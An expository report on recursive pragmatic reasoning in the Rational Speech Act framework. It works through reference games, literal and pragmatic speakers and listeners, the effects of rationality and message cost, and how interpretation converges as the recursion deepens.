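# Recursive pragmatic reasoning between neural speakers and listeners: how its depth affects the interpretation of ambiguous messages

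## Reference games and literal agents

Listeners use pragmatic reasoning to infer what a speaker meant from the literal meaning of a message. Suppose a speaker wants a listener to pick one of three objects, a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, and says "red". Taken literally, the message fits two objects, so the listener can only guess between them. A listener who considers what else the speaker could have said does better. A speaker who wanted the red square could have said "square", which fits no other object, so the target is probably the red circle. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) illustrate this inference with a similar scene in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*.

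The inference depends on the whole set of objects and messages. If the blue object were a triangle, "circle" would single out the red circle just as "square" singles out the red square, and "red" would again leave the listener with an even guess between the two red objects.

A speaker can reason in the same way, saying "red" for the red circle because they expect the listener to work out what it means. The listener can then expect the speaker to rely on this, the speaker can expect the listener to expect it, and so on, with no natural stopping point. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, models this reasoning as a recursion, in which each round takes the previous round's result as its input. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have run the recursion on top of neural networks. The question of depth is how many rounds to compute and what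 each one adds.

### Grice and Lewis

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the idea that listeners learn from what a speaker chose not to say. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that conversation is usually cooperative and that cooperative speakers generally follow certain maxims, such as being as informative as the exchange requires. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer works out what the speaker must be thinking for the remark to be cooperative after all. Grice called this an implicature. One of his examples is a testimonial for a philosophy job that praises the candidate's English and regular attendance and says nothing else. The writer taught the candidate and knows the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, although the letter never says so. Grice's general recipe for these inferences is already recursive, since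 the speaker "knows (and knows that I know that he knows)" that the hearer can see what the remark requires.

The philosopher David Lewis asked how signals come to have meaning. His 1969 book *Convention* started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, one lantern if by land and two if by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). In the simplest version of Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Both earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. *Convention for One* (2026) stresses that either signal can stand for either state, as long as both players use the same pairing.

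A reference game is a signalling game whose messages already have conventional meanings, as Franke and Degen (2016) put it in *Reasoning in Reference Games*. These meanings give pragmatic reasoning a starting point by favouring one code over the other. Without them, as in Lewis's game, the two codes are symmetric, and reasoning about one's partner favours neither.

### The game and the lexicon

*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) describes a game in which both players see the candidate objects, but only the speaker learns which one is the target. The speaker gives a description, the listener chooses an object, and both win if it is the target. Their games use two pictures, while other studies use three or more objects. Some studies fix a short list of possible messages that both players know, and others let the speaker write anything.

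Communication accuracy is the share of games in which the listener picks the target. It depends on both agents, so the same listener can score well with one speaker and badly with another. It also needs to be compared with chance, which is one half with two objects and one third with three.

What the messages mean before any reasoning is the business of the lexicon, a table or function that gives a number for how well each message fits each object. In the original RSA model the number is 1 if the message is true of the object and 0 if it is false. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, write *m* for the object meant and *u* for the message (the utterance), and define the literal listener, L0, by

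L0(m|u) ∝ lexicon(m,u) · P(m)

The left side is the probability that L0 picks object *m* on receiving message *u*. P(m) is the prior probability that *m* is the target, before any message is sent. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so L0 multiplies each object's lexicon entry by its prior, then divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The table below shows the opening example with equal priors and speakers limited to one word. Each cell gives the lexicon entry and, in brackets, L0's probability.

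| Message | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) | 0 (0) |
| "blue" | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| "circle" | 1 (0.5) | 0 (0) | 1 (0.5) |
| "square" | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |

Priors can make the literal listener L0 favor one object without any pragmatic reasoning. If the red circle is the target in half of all games and the other two objects in a quarter each, L0 gives the circle a probability of two thirds on hearing "red". *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) therefore assumes equal priors unless stated otherwise, so that any preference in the listener's answer comes from reasoning about the speaker. Franke and Degen measured how much each object stood out to people and used this as the prior only for the listener one level up, not the literal listener.

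A graded lexicon replaces the 1s and 0s with degrees of fit. This suits colour words, since a navy patch and a cyan patch may both be blue but one is a better example of blue. Naszádi and colleagues use a network to score each pair of image and message, then raise *e* to the power of each score and normalise. If "red" scores 2 for the red circle, 1.5 for the red square and −1 for the blue circle, the literal listener assigns them about 60%, 37% and 3%. This listener favours the red circle because the network rates it as the better red, without considering the speaker. So a neural listener's correct answer to an ambiguous message is not, on its own, evidence of pragmatic reasoning.

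Under a graded lexicon every object keeps some probability, like the blue circle's 3%, and later rounds of recursion can increase it. A true-or-false lexicon can rule an object out permanently, because the recursion only multiplies and rescales probabilities and so cannot raise a 0.

### Literal speakers and literal pairs

The literal speaker, S0, picks messages that fit the target and ignores how a listener will read them. With a true-or-false lexicon and messages of equal cost, it chooses at random among the true ones. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (Monroe and Potts, 2015) gives the example of a man with a beard and glasses who stands beside another man with glasses. A literal speaker says "glasses" as often as "beard", although only "beard" identifies him.

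In the opening example, pairing S0 with L0 gives a baseline accuracy of two thirds, against one third for blind guessing. Both words that fit the red circle also fit another object, so the pair wins half of those games. For the red square, S0 says "square" half the time, which always succeeds, and "red" the other half, which succeeds half the time, so the pair wins three quarters of those games. It also wins three quarters of the games for the blue circle. The pair could win every game with literally true words if both agents used "red" for the red circle, "square" for the red square and "blue" for the blue circle. They fall short because neither agent takes the other into account.

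This report calls agents neural when trained networks supply the lexicon, the speaker, or both. Andreas and Klein trained both literal agents. Their listener, L0, learned to tell a captioned picture from a random other picture. Their speaker, S0, learned to caption one picture at a time, so it never received the distractor (the object that is not the target) as input. One of their target pictures shows an owl that wears a hat and sits in a tree. Captions about the hat and the tree would be equally true, but only the tree separates the target from the other picture, and S0 has no basis for favoring the caption about the tree.

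Other learned speakers are literal in a weaker sense. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) trained its S0 on messages that people wrote to a partner in a game with three colour patches, with all three patches as input. The network averaged 2.0 words when the colours were far apart and 3.7 when they were close together, much like the people (1.7 and 3.3). It performs no step of reasoning about a listener, but the people did, and it learned some of their pragmatics by imitating them. Adding recursion to such a speaker therefore measures what explicit reasoning adds to the pragmatics the network has already learned, which may be much less than the total effect of pragmatics.

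In *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020) gave their two networks no human language, and the agents invented a code by playing the game repeatedly. The code was nearly the same for similar colours such as red and magenta. With two objects per game, the literal pair reached 90.1% accuracy overall, but only 53.0% when the objects had the same or similar colours, close to the 50% expected by chance.

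### Ambiguity and its uses

In this literature, a message is ambiguous when its literal meaning fits more than one of the objects in view. This differs from the ambiguity of a word with two dictionary senses, as in Grice's example of a man "in the grip of a vice", who may have a bad habit or have his sleeve caught in a tool. "Red" keeps the same relevant sense in every context, but it is ambiguous only when more than one object in view is red. With a graded lexicon, a message is more ambiguous the more evenly the literal listener L0 spreads its probability over the objects.

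Grice's maxims of manner include both "avoid ambiguity" and "be brief", and these conflict when a speaker refers to the red circle, because no single word identifies it literally. A speaker has to say "red circle" to a literal listener but can use one word with a listener who reasons. This brevity is the main argument for ambiguity. The survey *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives an everyday example in which a cook asks for "the knife" and the helper works out from the task whether a bread knife or a steak knife is needed.

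In simulated games with messages of one or two words, Naszádi and colleagues measured how much shorter a speaker's messages were when it expected a reasoning listener instead of a literal one. With five images in view, the average length fell from 1.24 words to 1.09. With three images, it fell from 1.07 to 1.01. The reduction is small because one word was usually enough, and it grows with the number of images.

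Speakers do not always save words by being ambiguous. In the colour game of Monroe and colleagues, speakers used more words as the colours drew closer together, yet listeners' accuracy still fell, from 97% when all the colours were far apart to 83% when all were close. Monroe and Potts note that speakers also add unnecessary words, saying "the man with the long beard and sweater" when mentioning the beard would have been enough. One explanation they offer, also suggested by Goodman and Frank (2016) in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, is that speakers hedge against a listener who does not reason. The hedge is sensible because a short ambiguous message helps only when the speaker has judged the listener correctly, and *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, a study from February 2026, cites earlier work in which some people consistently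 chose literal interpretations.

### Numbering the levels

The recursion begins with L0, the literal listener. S1 is a speaker that reasons about L0 and favours messages L0 would interpret correctly. L1 is a listener that reasons about S1, S2 is a speaker that reasons about L1, and so on. Depth is the number of speaker-and-listener rounds above the literal agents, so S1 and L1 are at depth 1, and S2 and L2 are at depth 2. The listener who picked the circle on hearing "red" was an L1. Goodman and Frank start from a literal listener to stop the regress and to bring the conventional meanings of words into the calculation.

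S0 is not part of this chain, but some papers build a listener directly on it. In the opening example, S0 says "red" half the time for both the red circle and the red square, so a listener that reasons about S0 still splits evenly between them when it hears "red". A listener that reasons about S1 leans towards the circle, because S1 prefers "square" for the square.

Monroe and colleagues use L1 for the listener built on S0. Like Naszádi and colleagues, they count every step, speaker or listener, as a new level, so both papers use L2 for the listener that reasons about S1. Franke and Degen count the same way but write R (for receiver) instead of L. A "level-2" listener in any of these papers has depth 1. The table converts their labels.

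| Work | L0 | S1 | L1 | S2 | Labels with no counterpart in this numbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naszádi and colleagues | L0 | S1 | L2 | S3 | none |
| Monroe and colleagues | L0 | S1 | L2 | not used | L1, which reasons about S0 |
| Franke and Degen | R0 | S1 | R2 | not used | R1, which reasons about S0; S2, which reasons about R1 |
| Goodman and Frank | Lit | S | L | not used | none |
| Monroe and Potts | not used | not used | not used | not used | L1, which reasons about S0; S1, which reasons about that L1 |

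The papers by Andreas and Klein, Kang and colleagues, Scontras and colleagues, and Zaslavsky and colleagues need no conversion, although Kang and colleagues' two-round hierarchy ends at S2 and has no L2.

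## How speakers and listeners reason about each other: a worked example

Two rules produce every agent above the literal listener L0. One turns a listener into a speaker who reasons about that listener, and the other turns this speaker into a listener one level higher. In the notation of Zaslavsky and colleagues, with *t* for the depth (1, 2, 3 and so on), they are:

Sₜ(u|m) ∝ exp(α · [log Lₜ₋₁(m|u) − C(u)])

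Lₜ(m|u) ∝ Sₜ(u|m) · P(m)

### What the symbols mean

The object *m*, the message *u* and the prior P(m) are the same as in the formula for L0. Sₜ(u|m) is the probability that the speaker sends *u* when the target is *m*. To compute it, the speaker starts with the natural logarithm of Lₜ₋₁(m|u), the probability that the listener one level down would pick the target on hearing *u*. This logarithm is 0 if that listener is sure to pick the target, and it falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Subtracting C(u), the cost of the message, gives the message's utility. The cost is a non-negative number that can represent the message's length or the effort of producing it. The speaker multiplies the utility by the rationality parameter α and exponentiates the result to get a positive weight. It then divides each weight by the sum of the weights for all the messages it could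 send for that target.

The speaker rule has an equivalent form that is easier to use by hand. Since exp(α · log L) is L to the power α, the weight of each message is

Lₜ₋₁(m|u)^α · e^(−α · C(u))

With α = 1 and no costs, the weight is just the lower listener's probability of getting the target right.

Franke and Degen justify the logarithm by assuming that the speaker wants the listener's beliefs to match the speaker's own. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A speaker who knows the target puts all their probability on one object, so the negative of the divergence equals the log of the probability that the listener gives to that object.

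The listener uses Bayes' rule. On receiving *u*, it multiplies the probability that the speaker would have sent *u* for each object by that object's prior, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The speaker and listener rules don't contain the lexicon, which enters the calculation only through L0.

### Three faces

Vogel, Gomez Emilsson and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Reason Pragmatically with Cognitive Limitations*, used a game with three faces, which several later papers adopted. One face has a hat and glasses (HG), one has glasses and a mustache (GM), and one has only a mustache (M). The speaker can say "hat", "glasses" or "mustache". "Hat" fits only HG, "glasses" fits HG and GM, and "mustache" fits GM and M. The calculations below assume that α is 1, message cost is zero and all three faces are equally likely targets.

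L0 splits probability evenly among the faces that a message fits. S1 weights each message by the probability that L0 gives the target. If the target is HG, "hat" has weight 1 and "glasses" has weight ½, so S1 says "hat" two thirds of the time. If the target is GM, "glasses" and "mustache" both have weight ½, so S1 says each half the time. If the target is M, only "mustache" is true, so S1 always says it.

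L1 then works backwards from S1's probabilities. S1 says "glasses" with probability ½ for GM and ⅓ for HG, so L1 assigns GM a probability of ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓) = 0.60. S1 says "mustache" with probability 1 for M and ½ for GM, so L1 assigns M a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + ½) = 0.67. The second round repeats the procedure with L1 in place of L0. The tables show the results.

| Target and message | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
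| HG, "hat" | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| HG, "glasses" | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| GM, "glasses" | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GM, "mustache" | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| M, "mustache" | 1 | 1 |

| Message and interpretation | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hat" means HG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "glasses" means HG | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| "glasses" means GM | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "mustache" means GM | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| "mustache" means M | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

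In the second round, the speaker's choice of word for GM changes most. S1 had no preference between "glasses" and "mustache", because both are equally ambiguous to L0. S2 prefers "glasses", because L1 picks GM 60% of the time on hearing it and only 33% of the time on hearing "mustache". This preference also makes "mustache" a better sign of M.

This example assumes equal priors, but Scontras and colleagues point out that a strong enough prior can outweigh the pragmatic inference. If L1's prior for HG were more than one and a half times its prior for GM, L1 would favour HG on hearing "glasses", with everything else unchanged.

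### Accuracy, pair by pair

A pair's accuracy for one target is the probability that the speaker sends a message times the probability that the listener then picks the target, summed over all messages. For HG, S1 and L0 score ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ = 0.833. The overall accuracy is the average over the three faces.

| Pair | HG | GM | M | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 with L0 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.611 |
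| S1 with L1 | 0.800 | 0.467 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| S2 with L1 | 0.829 | 0.505 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| S2 with L2 | 0.802 | 0.539 | 0.737 | 0.693 |
| S2 with L0 | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.619 |

The literal pair, S0 with L0, would score 0.583. Each step up the chain raises the average score, but not the score for every face. When L1 replaces L0, the score for M rises a lot and the scores for the other two faces fall slightly. GM's score falls because S1 still says "mustache" for GM half the time, and L1 favours M when it hears that word.

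With a literal listener, S2 does only slightly better than S1 (0.619 against 0.611). Unlike S1, S2 prefers "glasses" when the target is GM, but this doesn't help because L0 guesses between two faces whichever of GM's words it hears. The small gain comes entirely from S2 saying "hat" more often for HG.

These figures assume that the listener picks each face with the probability it assigns to that face. An L1 listener that always picked the most likely face would do better, winning 72% of games with S1 and 79% with S2. Moving to L2 would not change its results, because L1 and L2 favour the same face for every message.

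### What α changes

α controls how strongly S1 favours "hat" over "glasses" for HG. S1 gives "hat" a weight of 1 and "glasses" a weight of (½)^α, so it says "glasses" for HG 6% of the time at α = 4, compared with 33% at α = 1. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of α, with the limits in the first and last rows.

| α | "glasses" means GM, L1 | "glasses" means GM, L2 | "mustache" means M, L1 | "mustache" means M, L2 |
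|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | over 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

L1's reading of "mustache" stays at 0.67 for any value of the speaker's rationality α, because S1's two options for GM have equal weights, which remain equal when raised to the same power. Breaking the tie takes another round of reasoning, in which the speaker responds to a listener for whom the two words differ.

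When α is near 0, S1 picks a true message at random, as the literal speaker S0 does. It still never sends a false message, because false messages have weight 0. People sometimes do pick a false description, so Franke and Degen added a small constant to every message's weight to fit those choices.

Zaslavsky and colleagues give α a more exact meaning. They prove that the speaker rule maximises the sum of the randomness of the speaker's choices (their entropy) and α times the expected utility. For HG at α = 1, always saying "hat" has no randomness and a utility of 0, for a total of 0. Splitting evenly between "hat" and "glasses" scores 0.693 for randomness and −0.347 for utility, a total of 0.347. S1's two-to-one split in favour of "hat" totals 0.405, the highest possible. On this account, the speaker's imprecision is a kind of saved effort, and α sets how much accuracy counts relative to that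 saving.

### What cost changes

Costs matter only when they differ between messages, because an equal cost on every message cancels out when the speaker rescales. Suppose "hat" has a cost of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and the other words have a cost of zero. This halves the weight of "hat", so S1 says "hat" and "glasses" equally often for HG. L1 is back at 0.50 on hearing "glasses", because a speaker who meant HG might have been avoiding the higher-cost word.

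If "mustache" carries the same cost instead and "hat" is free again, S1 says "glasses" two thirds of the time for GM, and L1's probability that "glasses" means GM rises from 0.60 to 0.67. L1's probability that "mustache" means M also rises, to 0.75. So a cost on the target's own alternative strengthens the inference to the target, while a cost on a competitor's alternative weakens it.

Degen, Franke and Jäger (2013), in *Cost-Based Pragmatic Inference about Referential Expressions*, tested the second of these effects with 240 people. Participants learned a small invented language and spelled out its words by clicking on letters. In the critical trials, an ambiguous word fitted two figures, and the other word for the target had three, four or six letters. Listeners chose the target more often when that other word had six letters than when it had four, as the model predicts. The comparison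 with the three-letter group went in the same direction but was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a graded effect is modest.

Scontras and colleagues use the multiplied-out rule to connect S1 to Grice. With a true-or-false lexicon and equal priors, a message's weight is the product of its truth, its informativeness (one divided by the number of objects it fits) and its economy. These factors correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. Scontras and colleagues mistakenly print the economy factor as 1/log C(u). The rule gives e^(−C(u)), and both this factor and informativeness are raised to the power α.

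### Strict best responses

When α goes to infinity, the speaker always sends its best message and splits evenly between ties. This is iterated best response. Franke's *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation* gives a version that requires only counting, as long as the priors are equal. The speaker considers the messages that could lead the listener one level down to the target, and sends the one that listener could interpret in the fewest ways. The listener considers the objects for which the speaker one level down might have sent the message, and picks the one for which that speaker has the fewest messages to choose from. If no message or object qualifies, the agent falls back on literal meaning.

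In the three-face game, S1 now always says "hat" for HG and still chooses between "glasses" and "mustache" with equal probability for GM. S1 says "glasses" only for GM, so L1 always interprets it as GM. S1 says "mustache" every time for M and half the time for GM, so L1 assigns M a probability of two thirds when it hears that word. Because L1 always interprets "glasses" correctly, S2 stops using "mustache" for GM. L2 can then identify the face with certainty from any of the three words.

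"Mustache" takes a round longer to resolve than "glasses" because of what the speaker could have said instead. A listener who hears "glasses" can rule out HG because a speaker who meant HG could have said "hat", which was never ambiguous. A listener who hears "mustache" has to rule out GM, but the only other word for GM is "glasses", which is itself ambiguous until L1 has interpreted it. Longer chains take more rounds. For example, the game can be extended to five faces by giving the third a mustache and beard, the fourth a beard and scarf, and the fifth only a scarf, and adding the words "beard" and "scarf". On hearing "beard", L1 is evenly split between the third and fourth faces, L2 gives the fourth a probability of two thirds, and L3 is certain it is the fourth.

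Franke's listener would pick M on hearing "mustache" already at L1, since M has one message and GM has two. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *RSA vs IBR*, objects that a listener who is two thirds confident should not act as if it were certain. He prefers the RSA listener, which only updates its beliefs, and notes that it reaches the same end point slightly later in the recursion. The choice of listener affects accuracy. With a listener that guesses in proportion to its beliefs, S1 and L1 win 78% of games, S2 and L1 win 89%, and S2 and L2 win all of them. With Franke's listener, S1 and L1 win 83%, and S2 and L1 already win every game. Neither listener can make up for S1's coin toss, so perfect communication requires S2.

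Strict speakers are also very sensitive to small differences in cost. If "mustache" has a slightly higher cost than "glasses", S1 says "glasses" for GM instead of choosing at random, and L1 can interpret every word with certainty. If "glasses" has the slightly higher cost, S1 says "mustache" for both GM and M and never says "glasses". L1 then falls back on the literal meaning of "glasses", and both words remain as ambiguous as they were for L0. S2 therefore makes the same choices as S1, and accuracy stays at two thirds however many rounds follow. At α = 1, a tiny cost would barely change the results.

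### Starting from a literal speaker

The chain so far starts with L0, but it can also start with the literal speaker S0, followed by a listener who reasons about S0, a speaker who reasons about that listener, and so on. Franke computes both chains because he sees no good reason to rule out either starting point.

The first listener in the speaker-first chain can distinguish objects that share a message only by how many true messages each object has. Mayn and Demberg (2023) illustrate this in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* with a game about monsters and hats. If the target has one available message and its competitor has two, S0 sends the shared message more often for the target, so the listener can favor the target. If both have two, the shared message doesn't help the listener choose between them, as with "red" for the red circle and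 the red square.

Both situations occur with the three faces. On "mustache", the first listener of the speaker-first chain gives M 0.67, as L1 does. On "glasses", it gives HG and GM 0.50 each, since both have two words. The next speaker breaks the tie, and at α = 1 the next listener gives GM 0.64 on "glasses" and M 0.71 on "mustache". With strict speakers, that listener is certain about both words. "Glasses" is therefore resolved more slowly than "mustache", the reverse of the order in the listener-first chain. Overall accuracy at α = 1 is nevertheless the same in both chains, with successive pairs in the speaker-first chain scoring 0.611, 0.644 and 0.667, as S1 with L0, S1 with L1 and S2 with L1 do.

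The reversal explains why Vogel and colleagues call "mustache" a level-1 problem and "glasses" a level-2 problem. They describe level 1 as reasoning about a speaker who reasons about a literal listener (S1), but their ranking follows only if the chain starts from S0, as it does in their training procedure. People also find "glasses" harder, but this does not show which chain they follow, because L1 at α = 1 is also less sure of "glasses" than of "mustache".

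In Franke's main example, the two chains reach the same interpretation by different steps. "You may take an apple or a pear" normally means that either fruit is allowed, although it is literally true even if only apples are. Suppose the speaker could also say "You may take an apple" or "You may take a pear". In the listener-first chain, S1 never uses the "or" sentence, because it fits more situations than the others do. L1 takes each shorter sentence to mean that only the fruit it names is allowed, so S2 can convey that both are allowed only by using "or", and L2 understands this. In the speaker-first chain, the first listener takes "or" to mean that just one fruit is allowed, without knowing which. The next speaker then has no message that would convey that both are allowed, so when they are, it picks any true sentence at random. Because it uses "or" only in that situation, the second listener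 can work out that both fruits are allowed.

Schwarz finds this speaker-first derivation fragile. It fails if the hearer considers apples alone even slightly more likely than pears alone, or if the speaker has any preference for shorter sentences. It also does not extend to three fruits. He shows that it fails for an RSA speaker with a high but finite α too, because that speaker would occasionally say "or" in the other situations.

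Franke proves that, in any finite game of this kind, each chain settles after finitely many steps. The two chains can settle on different behaviour, and he knew of no natural condition that identifies the games in which they agree.

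## What happens as the recursion gets deeper

When α is 1, priors are equal and messages have no cost, each level of the recursion only rescales a table. The table starts as the lexicon, with messages in rows and objects in columns. L0 divides each row by its sum. S1 then divides each column by its sum, because at α = 1 it chooses messages in proportion to L0's probabilities. L1 divides the rows again, S2 the columns, and so on. Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, identify this as the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, so theorems about that algorithm describe what happens at unlimited depth in this special case.

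### Where the rescaling settles

*Concerning nonnegative matrices and doubly stochastic matrices* (Sinkhorn and Knopp, 1967) proves the condition under which the tables converge to a single limit where every row and column sums to 1. For a lexicon with as many messages as objects, this happens exactly when each message can be paired with a different object, with no zero entries among the pairs. In the three-face game, the only such pairing is "hat" with HG, "glasses" with GM and "mustache" with M. Entries that belong to no complete pairing shrink towards zero, so at unlimited depth each word refers to one face and the listener always identifies the face the speaker meant.

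Yuan and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because it guarantees every object a true message and every message an object, but it requires more than that. Suppose "red" is the only word for two different objects, while "blue" and "small" both fit only a third. Every object has a word and every word has an object, but the two red objects share one word. Baradat and Ventre (2022), in *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution*, prove that in such cases the rescaling eventually alternates between two tables. One table is the speaker's and the other is the listener's, so each agent still settles. The listener keeps guessing between the two red objects, however, and accuracy stays at two thirds.

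Having more messages than objects can also keep a pair from communicating perfectly at α = 1. The opening example has four words, "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", for three objects. On hearing "red", L0 gives the red circle a probability of 0.50, L1 gives it 0.60 and L2 gives it 0.64. With deeper recursion the probability approaches only 0.67, because the speaker ends up using all four words equally often overall and so still says "red" for the red square a quarter of the time. With α = 2, L1 gives the red circle 0.71, L2 gives it 0.87, and the probability keeps rising towards 1.

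If every non-zero entry stays non-zero in the limit, the distance to the limit shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. Baradat and Ventre show that convergence is slower when some of these entries become zero, as in the three-face game. The speaker and listener in that game win 69% of the time with S2 and L2, and still only 80% with S5 and L5.

### Two objects and two messages

The smallest game shows why α = 1 is special. Write the listener's probabilities as a table.

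| | Object 1 | Object 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | a | b |
| Message 2 | c | d |

Let r be the cross-ratio, ad/bc. If r is greater than 1, message 1 favours object 1 relative to message 2. Multiplying a whole row by a number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, and so does multiplying a whole column. At α = 1 the recursion does nothing else, so r never changes. In the limit each row and column sums to 1, so the table has some p on one diagonal and 1 − p on the other. Then p²/(1 − p)² must equal r, and Yuan and colleagues solve this to get

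p = √r / (1 + √r)

At α = 1, recursion can balance a lopsided lexicon but cannot sharpen it. Suppose L0 assigns object 1 a probability of 0.9 given message 1 and 0.6 given message 2, so it favours object 1 whatever the speaker sends. Here r is 6. Given message 2, L1 assigns object 2 a probability of 0.67, L2 assigns it 0.70, and the limit is 0.71, so nearly all the change happens in the first round.

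For other values of α, the speaker first raises each entry to the power α, which turns r into r^α. The rescaling that follows does not change this value, so after t rounds the cross-ratio is r^(α^t). It grows without limit if α and r are both above 1, and it approaches 1 if α is below 1.

If a balanced listener gives the better-fitting object a probability of 2/3 for either message, the cross-ratio r is 4. At α = 1, the probability stays at 2/3 at every depth. At α = 2, r rises to 16 and then 256, and the probability rises to 0.80 and then 0.94. At α = 0.8, the probability falls to 0.64, then 0.61, and approaches 0.5 as the recursion continues. If r is exactly 1, as when two words are perfect synonyms, neither greater rationality nor deeper recursion distinguishes them.

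In this game, two rounds at α = 2 have the same effect as one round at α = 4, and people often treat depth and rationality as interchangeable in this sense. They are not interchangeable at α = 1, where extra rounds have no effect, or below 1, where extra rounds make interpretation worse.

Larger tables have many cross-ratios. Each is the product of the entries along one complete pairing of messages with objects, divided by the product along another. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) shows that two tables reach the same limit under rescaling exactly when they have the same cross-ratios. So at α = 1, the chains that start from L0 and S0 end in the same place whenever a limit exists, because both start by rescaling the same lexicon. This is not guaranteed for Franke's strict speakers and listeners.

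### What zeros change

A zero in the lexicon makes the cross-ratio infinite from the start, and raising it to any finite power α leaves it infinite. Yuan and colleagues use two shades of blue, where "blue" fits both and "cyan" fits only one. L0 splits "blue" evenly between them. At α = 1, L1 gives the non-cyan shade a probability of 3/4 on hearing "blue", L2 gives it 5/6, and L3 gives it 7/8. The probability continues to rise towards 1 but reaches 99% only at L49.

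The next table gives the probability of the right reading in both games. Columns without a zero are for the balanced listener from above, and columns with a zero are for the listener hearing "blue".

| Listener | No zero, α = 0.8 | No zero, α = 1 | No zero, α = 2 | One zero, α = 0.8 | One zero, α = 1 | One zero, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
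| L1 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| L2 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| L3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | over 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |

When the lexicon contains a zero, greater depth helps even at α = 0.8, although the listener does not become certain. The speaker can never use "cyan" for the other shade, so "blue" always carries some information about which shade the speaker means. Neural lexicons usually have no exact zeros, so the columns without a zero are the better guide to neural listeners, except where the network's scores are low enough to be effectively zero.

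### Accuracy in simulated games

Yuan and colleagues tested whether more recursion always helps. They generated random lexicons with between 10 and 50 messages and the same number of objects, setting each entry to 1 with probability 0.1 and to 0 otherwise. For each size they drew 200 lexicons and computed the accuracy of a speaker paired with the listener it reasons about, at α = 1 and for up to 50 recursions. They count each new speaker or listener as a recursion, so 50 recursions make 25 rounds.

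Accuracy rose with depth for every lexicon size, but most of the gain came in the first few recursions, especially in the larger lexicons. The design allows some objects to have no true message, and no depth of reasoning can help a speaker refer to them. In a 10-by-10 lexicon, the chance of this is 35% for each object.

In a further test, each agent kept only its k most likely options after each step, setting the other probabilities to zero and rescaling those it kept. This is closer to the situation of a speaker with a large vocabulary, who cannot weigh every possible message. The limit raised accuracy, most of all when both agents used it. Small values of k worked best because they quickly pushed the pair towards one word per object.

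Keeping two options (k = 2) worked better than keeping one (k = 1). With k = 1, each agent commits at once, and the speaker and listener may commit to different codes. They cannot repair the mismatch because a discarded option never comes back. The lopsided listener above fails for a different reason with k = 1. It favours object 1 on both messages, so it drops object 2 in the first step, and no message can refer to object 2 again. With k = 2, it keeps both objects and recovers within a round.

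For a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues used data from the colour game of Monroe and colleagues, counting how often people used each of 261 single words for each of 128 colour categories. Small values of k again gave the highest accuracy. By the end of the recursion, words had become more specific. For example, people had used "bluish" infrequently for several of the colours shown, but it ended up tied to one of them. The counts already reflect pragmatic choices, so they are not a purely literal lexicon, but treating them as the output of S1 did not change the pattern.

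A speaker and listener that reason recursively about each other might develop a private code that nobody else understands. Yuan and colleagues reply that recursion never creates a new link between a word and an object. This argument is much stronger for a count table full of zeros than for a neural lexicon, which usually has no zeros and so already links every word to every object.

They conclude that more recursion always increases accuracy, whatever the vocabulary size, and suggest adding rounds to neural models such as Andreas and Klein's. Their results support the conclusion for the lexicons they tried at α = 1, but the two-object game at α = 0.8 shows that it doesn't hold in general.

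### What the recursion maximises

Zaslavsky and colleagues explain the failure by extending their proof about the speaker rule to the whole recursion. The speaker rule maximises the speaker's randomness plus α times the expected utility when the listener is fixed, and Bayes' rule maximises the same total when the speaker is fixed. Because the two agents take turns maximising this total, it can never fall from one step to the next, and since it has an upper bound, it converges.

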